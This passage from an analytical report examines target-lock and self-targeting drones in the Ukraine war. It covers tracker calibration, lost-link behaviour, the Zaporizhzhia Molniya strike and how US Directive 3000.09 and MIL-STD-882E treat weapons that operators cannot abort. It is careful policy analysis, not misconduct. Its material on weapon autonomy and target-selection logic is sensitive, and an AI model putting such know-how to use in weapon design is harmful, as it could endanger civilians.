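The rule requires a real probability, and a confidence score usually isn't one. A score is *calibrated* if it matches how often the software is right, so that nine in ten locks scored at 0.9 are correct. *How To Make Your Cell Tracker Say "I dunno!"* (2025), a paper on tracking cells under a microscope, measures calibration by grouping predictions with similar scores and comparing each group's average score with its success rate. *Uncertainty-Guided Inference-Time Depth Adaptation for Transformer-Based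 Visual Tracking* (2026) found that some confidence measures followed tracking quality closely but were badly calibrated, which made them unreliable for setting thresholds.

Poor calibration can turn a gain into a loss. With V at 1 and H at 9, 100 attacks that succeed 95% of the time produce a net gain of 50 (95 − 45). If the software reports 95% but is right only 80% of the time, they produce a net loss of 100 (80 − 180). The drone would continue in both cases because the reported score of 0.95 is above 0.9.

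Engineers can check calibration on recorded video without losing drones, but they need a lot of footage. If 100 locks all score about 0.9 and 90 turn out to be correct, the true rate could plausibly be from about 84% to 96%. The recordings would also have to resemble the attacks. A score calibrated on open roads in winter may be far too high among trees in summer.

Even a calibrated tracker gives only part of p. Suppose there is a 98% chance that the drone is still following the marked truck, and a 10% chance that civilians have reached the truck since the lock. The probability of a correct hit is 0.98 × 0.90, or about 88%, which is below the threshold. The drone still attacks, because its software reports 98% and can't measure the chance that civilians are present. The crew would have to estimate that chance before launch from what they know of the road.

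Somebody also has to set H, which means deciding how many destroyed trucks would justify one dead civilian. A commander, a lawyer and a manufacturer are unlikely to choose the same figure. Leaving H unset doesn't avoid the choice, because a drone that always continues behaves as if H were zero. A legal rule that required the drone to abort would override the calculation.

### What the makers disclose

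According to public accounts, the TFL-1 continues towards its last target when the link fails. A New York Times account in the AI Incident Database describes a pilot who locked a Bumblebee onto a building and released it from control. The drone lost its signal on the way down and continued the attack.

The public accounts of the TFL-1, the VGI-9 and NORDA's software cited here describe how a pilot marks a target and how the drone reaches it, but contain far less about what happens when the lock itself fails. They don't give a confidence threshold for aborting, a rule for searching again or a way to disarm the warhead in flight. The makers may have built such functions and kept them confidential, since an enemy who knew what made a drone abort could try to trigger it.

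DroneXL reports that drones from Eric Schmidt's venture hit their targets in over 70% of autonomous attacks, but the figure doesn't distinguish drones that aborted from those that crashed or hit something else. The published scenario for the Ukrainian defence ministry's September test included no situation in which the drone should have aborted, so a drone that couldn't abort could have passed.

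## Following a chosen target and choosing a new one

A drone that loses sight of a truck and later dives on one is still carrying out the pilot's decision if it has found the same truck. If it has found a different truck, no person chose that target. The two attacks look alike from the ground, so telling them apart means looking at what people had decided before the link failed.

### Who picked the object

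One way to tell who selected a target is to ask what would count as a mistake. If a pilot marks one truck in a convoy and the drone hits the truck behind it, the drone has missed, however similar the trucks are. If a crew sends a drone to attack any truck on the road, hitting either truck is a success, because the crew specified only a kind of target and let the software choose which one to hit.

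This test gives the following answers for five instructions, from the narrowest to the broadest:

| Instruction | Hitting a different truck | Who chose the object |
|---|---|---|
| Attack this truck | Mistake | The pilot |
| Attack this truck, and find it again if it disappears | Mistake | The pilot |
| Attack this truck, or a similar one if it disappears | Allowed | The pilot or the software |
| Attack any truck in this area | Success | The software, from a class that people set |
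| Attack anything in this area | Success | The software |

Whether a drone is following a chosen target or choosing a new one can depend on how large an "object" is. Guidance software might aim for the thin armour at the back of a tank, and few people would call that target selection, since the same crew is inside wherever the charge hits. A petrol station is different, because a drone that hits the pumps may kill different people from one that hits the shop. It seems reasonable to say that a person has chosen the target only if they picked something small enough that the harm is much the same wherever the drone hits it.

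Wood and colleagues separate "last mile" weapons that make the final selection from those that use autonomy as a fail-safe when the link goes down. Knowing that autonomy is a fail-safe doesn't show whether the operator or the software chooses the target, because the weapon could continue to the truck the operator marked or look for any truck. South Korea's Cheongeom anti-tank missile, for example, has software that can capture fixed targets "in case of emergency" without the operator.

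### One marked vehicle, and an older kind of missile

A drone locked onto one marked vehicle works much like a fire-and-forget missile, which guides itself to a target a person has chosen. Ukrainian troops have used one such missile, the American Javelin, throughout the full-scale war. Its gunner frames a vehicle in an infrared sight, and the missile locks on before launch. Once launched, it has no link to the gunner, so nobody can call it back.

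Armies accepted weapons that the operator cannot control after launch, such as the Javelin missile, long before anyone fitted target lock to an FPV drone. Someone who accepts the Javelin but objects to target lock therefore needs a reason other than the missing operator link.

A Javelin costs more than a hundred times as much as an FPV drone, so armies use it sparingly. By contrast, NORDA Dynamics had supplied front-line units with more than 50,000 of its Underdog guidance modules by the end of 2025, according to The New York Times' *The Dawn of the A.I. Drone* (2025). The Javelin gunner looks at the target directly through a good sight, while the FPV pilot depends on a video signal that may be breaking up.

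With longer-range guidance, more time can also pass between the pilot choosing a target and the drone reaching it. NORDA's early modules guided the drone over the last 400 metres, and by summer 2025 its software could do so over the last 2,000, which takes a drone 72 seconds at 100 km/h. With the low-resolution camera in the earlier examples, a six-metre truck 2,000 metres away is about one pixel long, so the pilot would need a much better camera or a lens with a narrower field of view to identify the target.

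The most important difference between a drone and a missile is probably that a drone can try again. A missile that loses its target hits the ground within seconds, but a quadcopter may have minutes of battery left and could turn round and search if programmed to.

The Bumblebee attack that continued after the drone lost its signal is an example of the simple case. A Ukrainian surveillance drone had spotted signs that a Russian drone team had moved into abandoned warehouses near Borysivka, a village on the Russian border. Another pilot attacked twice with ordinary quadcopters, but Russian jammers stopped both attacks. A pilot called Lipa then flew a Bumblebee there. His navigator, Bober, checked the drone's picture against a digital map and agreed they had found the right building. Lipa released the drone, which hit an outside wall.

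Two people chose that building, so software did not select the target, although LB.ua has described the Bumblebee's AI as picking out a target. The software kept the drone on an object that couldn't move, and it was unlikely to switch to anything nearby. People can choose a target without knowing who is inside. The crew had signs that soldiers were in the warehouses, and afterwards it was unclear whether the explosion had harmed anyone.

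Software can also help a pilot choose a target. The guidance system that Mex described to Reuters would shift a badly placed mark onto the nearest car. The pilot has chosen that car if they see the mark settle on it and then confirm the attack, but if the mark moves after the pilot's last look, the software has selected the target.

### Finding the same truck again

A drone that loses sight of its marked truck behind trees and then finds it again is still pursuing the target the pilot chose, but the hard part is confirming that it is the same truck.

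The software's reliability depends on how many similar vehicles are near the target. Suppose it recognises the marked truck 95% of the time when it reappears, but also accepts a lookalike 30% of the time. If the truck was alone on the road, any truck the software accepts is the right one. If there is one lookalike, and either truck is equally likely to appear first, then when the software accepts the first truck it detects, that truck is the right one 76% of the time (0.95 ÷ 1.25). With three lookalikes, as in a small convoy, the figure falls to 51%.

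Time makes this worse, because the truck could be in more and more places. These are the limits for a truck that can drive at 50 km/h in any direction:

| Time out of sight | Furthest the truck could have gone | Area it could be in |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 seconds | 10 m | 300 square metres |
| 10 seconds | 139 m | 6 hectares |
| 1 minute | 833 m | 2.2 square kilometres |

Roads and terrain would reduce these areas, but the areas would still grow quickly. A truck could drive almost 17 km in the 20 minutes that the drone in the rain test spent off course.

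After searching long enough for a truck it has lost, a drone can identify it by little more than its appearance and rough location. The drone is still instructed to attack one vehicle, but it behaves much like one ordered to attack any vehicle of that type in the area. Makers could prevent this by limiting the search to a few seconds and having the drone abort if it sees two good candidates. Drones with these limits would miss some targets they could have hit, mostly in convoys, where the buyer may want hits most.

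### When another truck will do

If a tracker drifts from the truck its operator chose onto a similar one, it has failed to follow its target, though the harm to the people in the second truck is the same as if it had been chosen. Calling this target selection would be misleading, because nobody decided that the drone should hit the second truck and the engineers would fix the fault if they could.

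Engineers could also produce the same behaviour on purpose. Software with object recognition has to keep checking which truck in view is the one the pilot marked. Without that check, the drone could attack the nearest truck instead.

An engineer might loosen the check because a drone that accepts substitutes will score better if the buyer counts a strike on any truck as a hit. A commander might also welcome this on a road that only military vehicles use. But a pilot may have marked the first truck because the second was parked outside a clinic, and the software has no record of that reason.

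If the check is loosened, a pilot who chooses one truck is therefore permitting the drone to attack any truck of that class. If the maker tells the crew this, they can avoid using the drone near a clinic. If not, the pilot believes he or she has chosen the target, when the software may choose another.

### Any target of a given kind

Weapons that choose among targets of a given kind have existed for decades. Wood and colleagues' examples include the Israeli anti-radar Harpy, the Brimstone anti-tank missile and the American LRASM, an anti-ship missile that can select a particular vessel from a group. They stress that such weapons work within specific limits people have set and don't search vast areas for something to hit.

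These weapons suit targets whose type is good evidence that an attack is justified. An air-defence radar that is transmitting is almost certainly military, and few bystanders are near a warship at sea. Vehicles on land are harder to judge by type. The original Brimstone missile could search for armoured vehicles by itself after launch, but Britain added a laser seeker for use in Afghanistan so that a person could pick out the target.

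The mix of vehicles in an area can matter more than the quality of the software. Suppose a recognition program correctly flags 90% of army trucks and wrongly flags 1% of civilian vehicles. In an area with ten army trucks and one civilian car, it will flag nine trucks on average and almost never the car, so about one flagged vehicle in 900 is civilian. In an area with one army truck and 50 civilian vehicles, it will flag an average of 0.9 trucks and 0.5 civilian vehicles, so more than a third of flagged vehicles are civilian. Whoever sets the boundary of the search area therefore has a large influence on what the drone attacks.

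In June 2026, Ukraine's defence ministry described onboard targeting inside a designated grid. If the crew sends a drone to hit a particular fuel depot whose location they know only roughly, the software is finding a target they have already chosen, but if they send it to hit any vehicles in the grid, the software chooses the target. A drone flying at 100 km/h with a camera that covers a strip 200 metres wide needs about three minutes to search a square kilometre, which is long enough for a vehicle to drive in after the crew last saw the area.

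X-Drone, a Ukrainian company, has trained software to search for a stationary target such as an oil-storage tank and hit it without a pilot, according to The New York Times. A crew that sends a drone to a depot with one tank has in effect chosen that tank, but if the depot has 20, the software has to choose one. That choice may hardly matter if nobody is near any of them.

Ukraine has also tested drones that choose their own targets in attacks on Russian-occupied Crimea. Mykhailo Fedorov, who had just lost his post as defence minister, described the weapon in an interview in late July 2026. According to *Political Turmoil Will Not Derail Killer Robot Program, Ousted Minister Says*, it has no radio connection to a pilot and was not in mass production. Fedorov was in a position to know and had no obvious reason to invent the tests, but he was also enthusiastic about such weapons and said he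 might work on them in the private sector.

Little else is known about the Crimea tests, including what the drones looked for and how large an area they searched. Gizmodo's *Fully AI-Guided Russian Drones Have Reportedly Killed Ukrainian Civilians* reports that they caused no civilian casualties. Meduza says, more carefully, that nobody had reported any deaths from them, which is all that outsiders can establish about attacks on occupied territory.

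Ukraine has plenty of material for training targeting software. *Enter the killer robots* (Kramer, 2026), a profile of Fedorov from that spring, reports that the defence ministry's library held more than 5 million annotated battlefield videos and that the ministry had opened its data to companies from allied countries. Fedorov's aides said the technology mostly identified equipment rather than soldiers. This fits Ukrainian engineers' statements that people are hard to recognise through cheap cameras, and it suggests that software will choose among vehicles and installations well before it can choose reliably among people.

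### The strike in Zaporizhzhia

Kramer (2026) reported in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (The New York Times) that a small winged Russian drone, a Molniya, killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. According to Ukrainian officers and drone experts, people had programmed it to fly to a particular petrol station, and its software picked the exact target, most likely the propane tanks, near the end of the flight.

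Some of the Ukrainian investigators' evidence is weaker than it looks. The Molniyas they examined had cameras but no antennas, and Meduza adds that none of the half-dozen or so drones in the group was transmitting. This rules out a pilot, and therefore a target lock set by a pilot in flight. It doesn't show that software chose the target, because a drone flying to fixed coordinates needs no antenna either. The investigators also found stored images of the terrain, but these only show how the drone navigated.

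The drones carried Nvidia Jetson Orin modules, small computers that cost a few hundred dollars and can run image-recognition software. Kateryna Bondar, the CSIS analyst, called the module "the best proof" that Russia was experimenting with autonomous AI. The module alone seems weaker evidence than that, because a weapon could use one purely to navigate. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) notes that Ukrainian intelligence had found the same module in a Russian cruise missile.

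The strongest evidence is the module's code, which Ukrainian officials said was unencrypted and showed which kinds of object the drone had learned to recognise and attack, including propane tanks. A drone that only flew to coordinates would not need that information.

Outsiders have checked only part of this account. Ukrainian officials showed reporters two other drones that had failed to explode, the reporters photographed the modules inside, and Nvidia confirmed what they were. Meduza points out that the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people doesn't appear in the article. For that drone, readers have to rely on Ukrainian officials, whose country is at war with Russia. Russia hasn't acknowledged the attack.

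Their account has some earlier support. Three days before the deaths, Zakharchenko (2026) reported in *Kremlin Employing AI-Controlled Attack, Recce Drones Over Zaporizhzhia* that Russia had begun using an autonomous Molniya in the region in large numbers. On balance, the drone probably had software for choosing its target.

It is less clear that the software chose anything before the drone exploded. Kramer writes that the drone crashed into a wall as it tried to reach the petrol station, as does Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026), a Norwegian report. The Insider says the drone failed to get round a building and exploded nearby, which is compatible with hitting a wall. But OECD's *AI-Guided Russian Drone Kills Three Civilians in Ukraine* (2026), an AI-generated summary in an incident database, says the drone selected the petrol station and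 hit it. Tu.no and The Insider both cite The New York Times, so they don't independently confirm the crash into a wall, but the OECD summary gives no reason to prefer its version.

If the drone did hit a wall on the way, its software didn't select the three people who died and may not yet have selected a tank. In that case, they died because someone sent an explosive drone into a city when no pilot could steer it around buildings. A drone flying to fixed coordinates could have killed them in the same way.

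The broader descriptions of the strike therefore warrant caution. Ruberry (2026) reports in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* that experts believe these were the first deaths Russia had inflicted without a human in the loop. Bondar made the narrower claim that this would be the first documented case of a Russian drone with a self-targeting system causing civilian deaths. That claim fits the evidence better because it doesn't depend on what the software was doing when the drone crashed.

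The case also shows that even a small target area can leave the software a choice. People chose the petrol station, which is far more specific than a grid square or a stretch of road, but left the software to choose among the tanks and other objects there. That choice could have determined who was close to the explosion.

### Anything in the area

The broadest instruction doesn't specify what kind of target to attack. Ukrainian forces tried it once, in about 2024, according to Alexander Kokhanovskyy, head of the Ukrainian drone maker Aero Center, whose account appears in New Scientist's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026).

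By this account, a military unit launched ten quadcopters towards a section of the front near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar, in eastern Ukraine. According to dev.ua, the drones flew three to five kilometres in about ten minutes, then switched to what Kokhanovskyy called "Terminator mode" to search for and attack targets. They had no link and sent back no video. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026) quotes him as saying, "Everything it sees will be killed." Crews later flew piloted drones over the area and found what he described as "a couple of soldiers, one truck".

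The evidence for this is thin. Kokhanovskyy wasn't at the test, according to Glavnoe.in.ua, and the Ukrainian government hasn't confirmed it. The piloted drones could show bodies and a damaged truck, but because other weapons were also killing people on that part of the front, it would be hard to tell from the air what had hit them. Kokhanovskyy also has a business interest. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) reports that he wants Ukraine to loosen its rules on autonomous targeting and is building a battery of 64 autonomous interceptor drones.

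On the other hand, the test probably took place. Someone inventing a success to sell drones would probably have claimed more than two soldiers and a truck, and wouldn't have added that nobody used the system more widely afterwards. It is less certain that the drones caused the deaths.

Even if they did, we can't tell much from the result about how well they worked. Ten drones apparently hit at most three targets, but several may have hit the same one, and nobody has published how many crashed or found nothing. The army apparently didn't repeat the experiment. One academic quoted in the coverage concluded that the test must have shown that keeping humans involved is more effective. That is possible, but the army could also have stopped because the drones might attack its own troops or civilians, both risks that InternetUA raises.

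When a drone is told to attack anything it finds, a wounded soldier or a lost Ukrainian patrol fits the instruction as well as a Russian tank does, so few of its choices could count as mistakes. The software must still distinguish a person or a truck from a tree, so "anything" means anything it has learned to detect. People control whom the drone attacks only by choosing where and when it searches. In the 2024 test, they made that choice about ten minutes before the drones began to search. With a target lock, a pilot whose drone is flying at 100 km/h and is 500 metres from a stationary target chooses that target about 18 seconds before impact.

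### Does target lock lead to target selection?

Target-lock software that only follows a patch of pixels could hardly be turned into a selection system, because it can't tell a truck from a bush and needs a person to mark the target. Software that recognises objects is much closer, because it already finds trucks in the picture and scores them. To choose one by itself, it would also need a search route, a way to stay inside the boundary without GPS, and a rule for picking among the trucks it finds. Long-range drones already navigate without GPS, and the rule could be as simple as taking the highest score.

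Making such a weapon work well is much harder. In 2025, a captain in charge of new technology in the Khartiia Brigade told The New York Times that Ukraine's progress was like being on the first floor of the Empire State Building. The captain and other technicians said that weapons with AI tended to be brittle and less accurate than weapons under skilled human control. The Crimea tests and the Molniyas suggest that both countries have since made a little progress, but neither has published results showing how accurate its drones are.

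Jamming gives armies a reason to develop drones that choose their own targets. Target lock is useless when jamming cuts the link before the pilot has found something to mark, so a radio drone that can find its own target seems like the obvious remedy. According to NPR, Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, has warned that AI might be leading battlefield decisions by 2027.

So far, though, target lock hasn't led automatically to target selection. If it had, the two technologies would have spread at more similar rates. In about 2024, Ukraine reportedly tried drones that choose their own targets, when it was still using target lock only selectively. By August 2026, the defence ministry wanted AI or machine vision on every drone at the front, while Fedorov's self-targeting drone was still in testing. A Ukrainian commander quoted by InternetUA said that his pilots used only semi-autonomous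 systems and that people always made the key decisions.

Policy is probably part of the reason. Ukraine's rules prohibit fully autonomous targeting in the final stage, according to Small Wars Journal, and Tom's Hardware reports that government officials have discussed relaxing them with defence companies. Those talks would be unnecessary if buying target lock had already settled the matter. Gerald Mako, a researcher at Cambridge, argues in Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) that the central challenge is deciding where humans must keep control, not solving a technical problem.

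Mako seems to be right that armies need to make a separate decision, but an engineer may end up making it instead of a minister or a general. The engineer could extend the time a drone searches for a lost truck from three seconds to three minutes, or loosen the check that it has found the same truck, and send out the change as a routine update. Either change would raise the number of hits. Mako warns that military institutions approve equipment assuming it will stay much the same, and are poorly prepared for software updates that can expand its abilities a week later.

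A buyer could check for such changes with a fairly cheap test after each update. A pilot would mark one truck, and testers would hide it before the drone arrives, leaving a similar truck in view. A drone built only to follow the marked truck should abort. If it dives on the similar truck, either its tracker has failed or its makers have allowed it to choose a substitute, and the buyer needs to find out which.

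## What written requirements say about lost links

An army's own rules determine whether its drones may finish an attack while out of contact with their operators, and few armies publish those rules in any detail. The US Defense Department does so in Directive 3000.09, which binds only the American military but is worded precisely enough to apply to a Ukrainian FPV drone with target lock.

The department issued the directive in November 2012 and rewrote it in January 2023. In March 2026, the Congressional Research Service (2026) still listed the 2023 version as the latest. DefenseScoop (2026) reported that President Donald Trump signed a memorandum on 5 June giving the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) adds that officials must review key guidance every year. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* describes this as the directive's first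 fixed revision cycle.

A new version would probably loosen the rules. DefenseScoop reports that the memorandum reverses several Biden-era oversight requirements, and Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes an earlier Pentagon order that implied a reassessment of existing restraints. Tan (2026) argued for a more limited update in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. The first two versions are worth comparing even if a third has since replaced them, because they treat a lost link quite differently.

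### A lost-link rule that disappeared

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) had a rule on lost links for semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms, meaning weapons that only engage targets a person has selected. Designers had to make sure that, with "degraded or lost communications", such a weapon would not select and engage a target that an authorised operator hadn't already selected. An administrative revision in 2017 did not change the rule.

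If a pilot marks a truck and jamming then cuts the link, the drone complies with the rule if it flies on and hits that truck, but not if it loses the truck behind some trees and its software is built to pick another one. The rule limited which target the drone could hit and didn't require it to stop, turn back or wait for its operator, so it allowed target lock more than a decade before Ukrainian FPVs had it.

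The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) no longer contains this rule. It now mentions jamming and degraded communications only in the glossary, among the possible causes of a "failure". Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that this list had carried over from 2012. The nearest replacement is an approval rule, under which a semi-autonomous weapon can skip a special review by senior officials only if its makers do not intend it to work as an autonomous weapon in any mode.

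In practice, under either version, a drone built to choose a new target when the link drops would need approval from senior officials before formal development and again before troops receive it.

The versions differ more in how they treat accidents. The 2012 rule was about design, so an engineer could read it as a duty to prevent the drone from switching trucks, whatever the cause. The 2023 exemption depends on what the makers intend, and they don't intend a tracker to drift onto a lookalike, so a drone with a poor tracker is still exempt. But the 2012 rule may not have covered drift either, because the 2012 glossary defines target selection as a "determination" that a target is to be engaged, and a drifting tracker makes no such determination.

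Drift does fall under the general duty, in both versions of the directive, to minimise failures that could lead to unintended engagements. The Department of Defense explained in 2023 that "minimise" means reducing the risk to an acceptable level while still achieving the mission, not getting the lowest possible risk by never engaging. A drone that aborted at even slight uncertainty would therefore go further than the directive requires, but the directive doesn't give a figure for acceptable risk.

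### Why a marked target counts as the operator's choice

Both versions classify an FPV with target lock as semi-autonomous. The definition includes weapons that use autonomy for "terminal guidance to home in on selected targets", provided that the operator keeps control over the decision to select them. The pilot makes that decision when locking onto the target, and the definition doesn't require that the pilot be able to reverse it.

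The definition also includes fire-and-forget missiles and homing munitions that lock on after launch, when the operator may no longer see what the seeker detects. Crews using these weapons must use tactics that "maximize the probability" that, when the seeker switches on, only the chosen targets are inside its acquisition basket, the area in which it could find something to attack.

This wording might stretch to cover a drone that loses track of its target truck and searches for it again. If the truck was alone on a forest road, a crew could fairly argue that nothing else was likely to be in the basket. The argument weakens as the search goes on, because the truck could have moved farther away and other vehicles may have driven in. The directive sets no minimum probability, so it doesn't establish when the search has gone on too long.

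An operator may also select a "specific target group" instead of a single object. The 2023 version is the first to define this term, and gives a particular formation of enemy tanks as one example. A general class of targets, or a particular model of tank, doesn't count.

If a pilot marks one truck in a convoy and the drone hits the truck behind it, the drone has missed. But if the pilot had selected the whole convoy, either truck would be a target the operator chose, and the directive would still treat the drone as semi-autonomous. An investigator would need a record of what the pilot decided before the link failed to tell the two cases apart. An instruction to hit "any truck on this road" would specify a class of targets, which would make the drone an autonomous weapon.

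A target-lock FPV therefore avoids the senior review, including the check that best fits the case of civilians walking up to a marked truck. Under the 2023 directive, reviewers must check that a weapon's design and planned use account for risks to people and things that aren't targets. A semi-autonomous drone still has to go through realistic testing and a legal review, but outsiders can't easily find out how strictly the Pentagon applies these requirements. DefenseScoop describes the department as largely unforthcoming about how it has used the directive.

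The directive may not cover the drones that leave the pilot most in control. It exempts munitions that an operator guides by hand, listing wire-guided munitions as an example. An FPV flown by hand over a fibre-optic cable seems to fit that exemption, although the directive also covers some functions of armed, remotely operated platforms.

The American directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Many people assume it requires more. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* quotes an army colonel in charge of counter-drone requirements, who said in 2021 that policy required a human "within the decision cycle at some point" to authorise an engagement. The article says the colonel was "simply wrong". *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (Scharre, 2023) notes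 that the rewritten directive kept the phrase about human judgment, which has been central to the American position at the United Nations. A careful decision to mark a truck could satisfy that requirement, and so could the decision to send the drone at all.

### Ending the attack or reaching the operator

One clause does apply to a drone already on its way. It says that a weapon must complete its attack within the limits its commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must either end the attack or get further input from the operator before continuing.

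The 2012 version required the weapon to "seek" additional input from a human operator, and the 2023 version changed that verb to "obtain". A jammed drone can seek input by transmitting a request that nobody receives, and a lenient reader of the 2012 text might have let it continue the attack after that. Under the 2023 wording, a drone that has reached its limits without a link can comply only by ending the attack itself, because it can't obtain an answer.

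This duty applies when the drone fails to stay within the intended limits, not when it loses the link. A crew that locks onto a truck beside a jammer, for example, expects to lose contact and intends the drone to complete the attack anyway. The only limit in the 2012 version was time. The 2023 version adds a geographic area and other relevant constraints. Scharre, who led the group that drafted the original directive, says this rules out weapons with no bounds in time and space.

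Time and distance limits can stop a long search, but they can't detect when the tracker has switched to the wrong target. Suppose a crew lets a drone attack only within 60 seconds of the lock and within 300 metres of the point where the pilot marked the truck. At 100 km/h, the drone reaches a parked truck 500 metres away in 18 seconds, well within the time limit. If the truck disappears and the drone is still searching after 60 seconds, it has to abort. But if the tracker jumps to another truck 40 metres away and the drone hits it after 19 seconds, the drone has attacked the wrong people without breaking either limit.

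Public accounts of Ukrainian modules describe no abort function, though the makers may have kept one confidential. A drone without one would fail this clause whenever it permanently lost its target. An American reviewer would therefore have better grounds to reject it for lacking an abort function than for lacking an operator in the last seconds. It is less clear how firmly the reviewer could insist, because Scharre notes that the testing and training measures behind this clause once had to "ensure" the result and now need only "provide sufficient confidence" in it.

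Both versions also require clear procedures for trained operators to activate and deactivate system functions. A pilot who can release the target lock while the link works has such a procedure, and the text doesn't require the procedure to keep working until impact.

The other comes from the Pentagon's AI principles, which the 2023 version incorporates. The "Governable" principle requires designers to preserve the ability to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that show unintended behaviour. This could mean stopping a drone in mid-dive, which would need a link or an onboard abort function. It could also mean grounding every drone with a faulty software version, which a unit can do from its workshop. The second reading is easier to satisfy but would not protect the people under the drone that revealed the fault.

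The directive is much stricter about "operator-supervised" autonomous weapons. These select their own targets, but operators must be able to intervene and end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable, even if the weapon fails. The glossary lists jamming among the causes of failure, so on a strict reading, operators must be able to intervene even under jamming. That is realistic for a gun wired to a control room on a ship, but it can't be guaranteed for a radio-controlled drone near a strong jammer.

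This strict definition doesn't cover target lock, because a pilot chose the target. An attack drone that selects its own targets would need senior approval even if its operator could always stop it, because the exemptions for supervised weapons cover only defensive uses, such as shooting down missiles aimed at a base.

### Software that nobody can interrupt

The 2023 version also tells designers to follow Military Standard 882E, the Pentagon's standard for system safety, which takes a different approach. Engineers using it list the ways in which a system could accidentally kill or injure someone or cause other damage. They then sort each software function by how much control it has over the hazard, and by whether anything else could step in. There are five categories:

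| Software control category | What the software does | Possible FPV example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | Controls something hazardous, with no possibility of planned detection and intervention in time | Target lock after the link fails |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | Controls something hazardous but leaves time for an independent safety mechanism, or displays information on which an operator must act at once | Target lock with a separate device that can disarm the warhead |
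| 3. Redundant fault-tolerant | Issues commands that a person or another system must complete, with independent backups | Software that proposes a target and waits for the pilot, if it has those backups |
| 4. Influential | Provides safety-related information, but avoiding an accident doesn't depend on the operator acting on it | A map of the approach route |
| 5. No safety impact | Has no control over the hazard and provides no safety-related information | Recording video for training |

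The safety standard's labels don't match the directive's. An FPV with target lock is a semi-autonomous weapon under the directive because a person selected the target. Its guidance software can still count as "autonomous" under the safety standard because nobody can interrupt it. An official who saw only one label could easily misunderstand how autonomous the drone is.

The category can also change during a single flight. With a good link and 400 metres to go, an operator who sees the drone heading for the wrong truck has time to act, which supports putting target lock in category 2. Once jamming cuts the link, the operator can no longer intervene, and the function belongs in category 1. It also belongs there in the last 90 metres or so, even with a perfect link, because at 100 km/h a human takeover would probably come too late. Engineers should classify the function by these worst cases,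 since buyers want target lock for flights in which the link fails.

The standard then sets how thoroughly engineers must check the software, based on the category and the severity of the possible accident. A strike on the wrong people could kill them, so it has the highest severity. At that severity, categories 1 and 2 require the most demanding level of checking: analysis of the requirements, architecture, design and code, and in-depth safety testing. Category 3 requires the same work except the code analysis.

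Losing the operator therefore changes the category from 2 to 1 but adds no work, because the required work was already at its maximum. If the pilot's confirmation had kept a function in category 3, removing that confirmation would add a code review. If engineers skip some of the work that category 1 requires, the programme manager must either pay for the missing work or get formal acceptance of a high risk, but the standard doesn't automatically ban the weapon.

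The standard allows something other than a human operator to serve as the safety mechanism in category 2. For example, a separate circuit could disarm the warhead when a timer runs out, as long as the circuit doesn't depend on the software it guards. It wouldn't need a link, but it would still need a way to detect the problem, and a timer can't detect that the tracker has switched to a different truck.

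### What a buyer's test can miss

A buyer could require terminal guidance under jamming, an operator abort, or both. Ukraine's September 2026 test, the closest thing to a published purchasing standard for target lock, required drones to hit targets with the pilot's hands off the controls but did not require an operator abort.

To see how the demands would conflict, suppose a ministry put both of these in one contract:

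- After the lock, the drone shall hit its target while jamming blocks all commands.
- The operator shall be able to abort the attack at any time before impact.

No drone can meet both requirements in the same flight, because the first assumes that no command arrives and the second depends on one arriving. A manufacturer could still pass both tests and receive a certificate listing two abilities the drone never has at the same time, because the testers might switch the jammer on for the first test and off for the second.

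The conflict comes from the words "operator" and "at any time". If the second line applied only while the drone was receiving commands, both lines could be true, but the second would then give no protection during jammed attacks. If the second line let the drone's own software abort, both could be true even under jamming, but the software could act only on errors it can detect.

The American directive contains a milder version of the same tension. It requires weapons to work against adversaries who take "realistic and practicable countermeasures", which in Ukraine certainly include jamming, and to have procedures for deactivation. The two requirements don't contradict each other outright, because the directive doesn't say that deactivation has to work during the countermeasures. The 2023 version makes senior Pentagon officials responsible for turning its general language into "concrete, testable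 requirements", so whoever writes those decides whether deactivation has to work under jamming.

### Ukraine's reported ban

Ukraine's rules are less clear. UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?*, published in August 2026, reports that the defence ministry's current rules ban full autonomy and require a person to check the target "in the final stages of interception". But it also states that Ukraine has no official policy or framework on deploying AI-driven autonomous weapons.

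Both statements could be true. A ministry can use internal orders or purchasing conditions to restrict its own forces without the government adopting a national policy. CSIS found in 2025 that Ukraine had no legal or policy definition of autonomy, which fits the second statement. Small Wars Journal also reported a ban on fully autonomous targeting in the final stage, but its wording is so close to UNITED24 Media's that the two reports may share a source. UNITED24 Media doesn't give the rules' title, date or number, so readers can't check whether they are orders, guidance or an official's summary of normal practice. Its report is therefore weak evidence of a binding requirement.

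For an FPV, verification "in the final stages" could mean that a person must verify the target either during the dive or when the pilot engages the lock. Every target-lock attack that continues after jamming cuts the link breaks the rule under the first reading, but almost all of them comply under the second.

The ministry's actions strongly suggest the second meaning. It has certified target-lock modules and recommended more for procurement, which it probably wouldn't do while banning the technology's main use. The rule might not concern FPVs at all, because "interception" usually means attacking something in the air, and Ukraine also uses AI on interceptor drones.

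Andrew Hoskins, a professor at the University of Edinburgh, told UNITED24 Media that the whole idea of a human in the loop is "nonsensical", because operators come under pressure to defer to the machine's speed and authority. This is a fair worry about software that suggests targets, but it applies less to an FPV pilot who finds and marks a truck unaided, since there is no machine recommendation to defer to. That pilot can meaningfully verify the target when locking onto it, but not after the link fails.

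### The duty to cancel and the talks in Geneva

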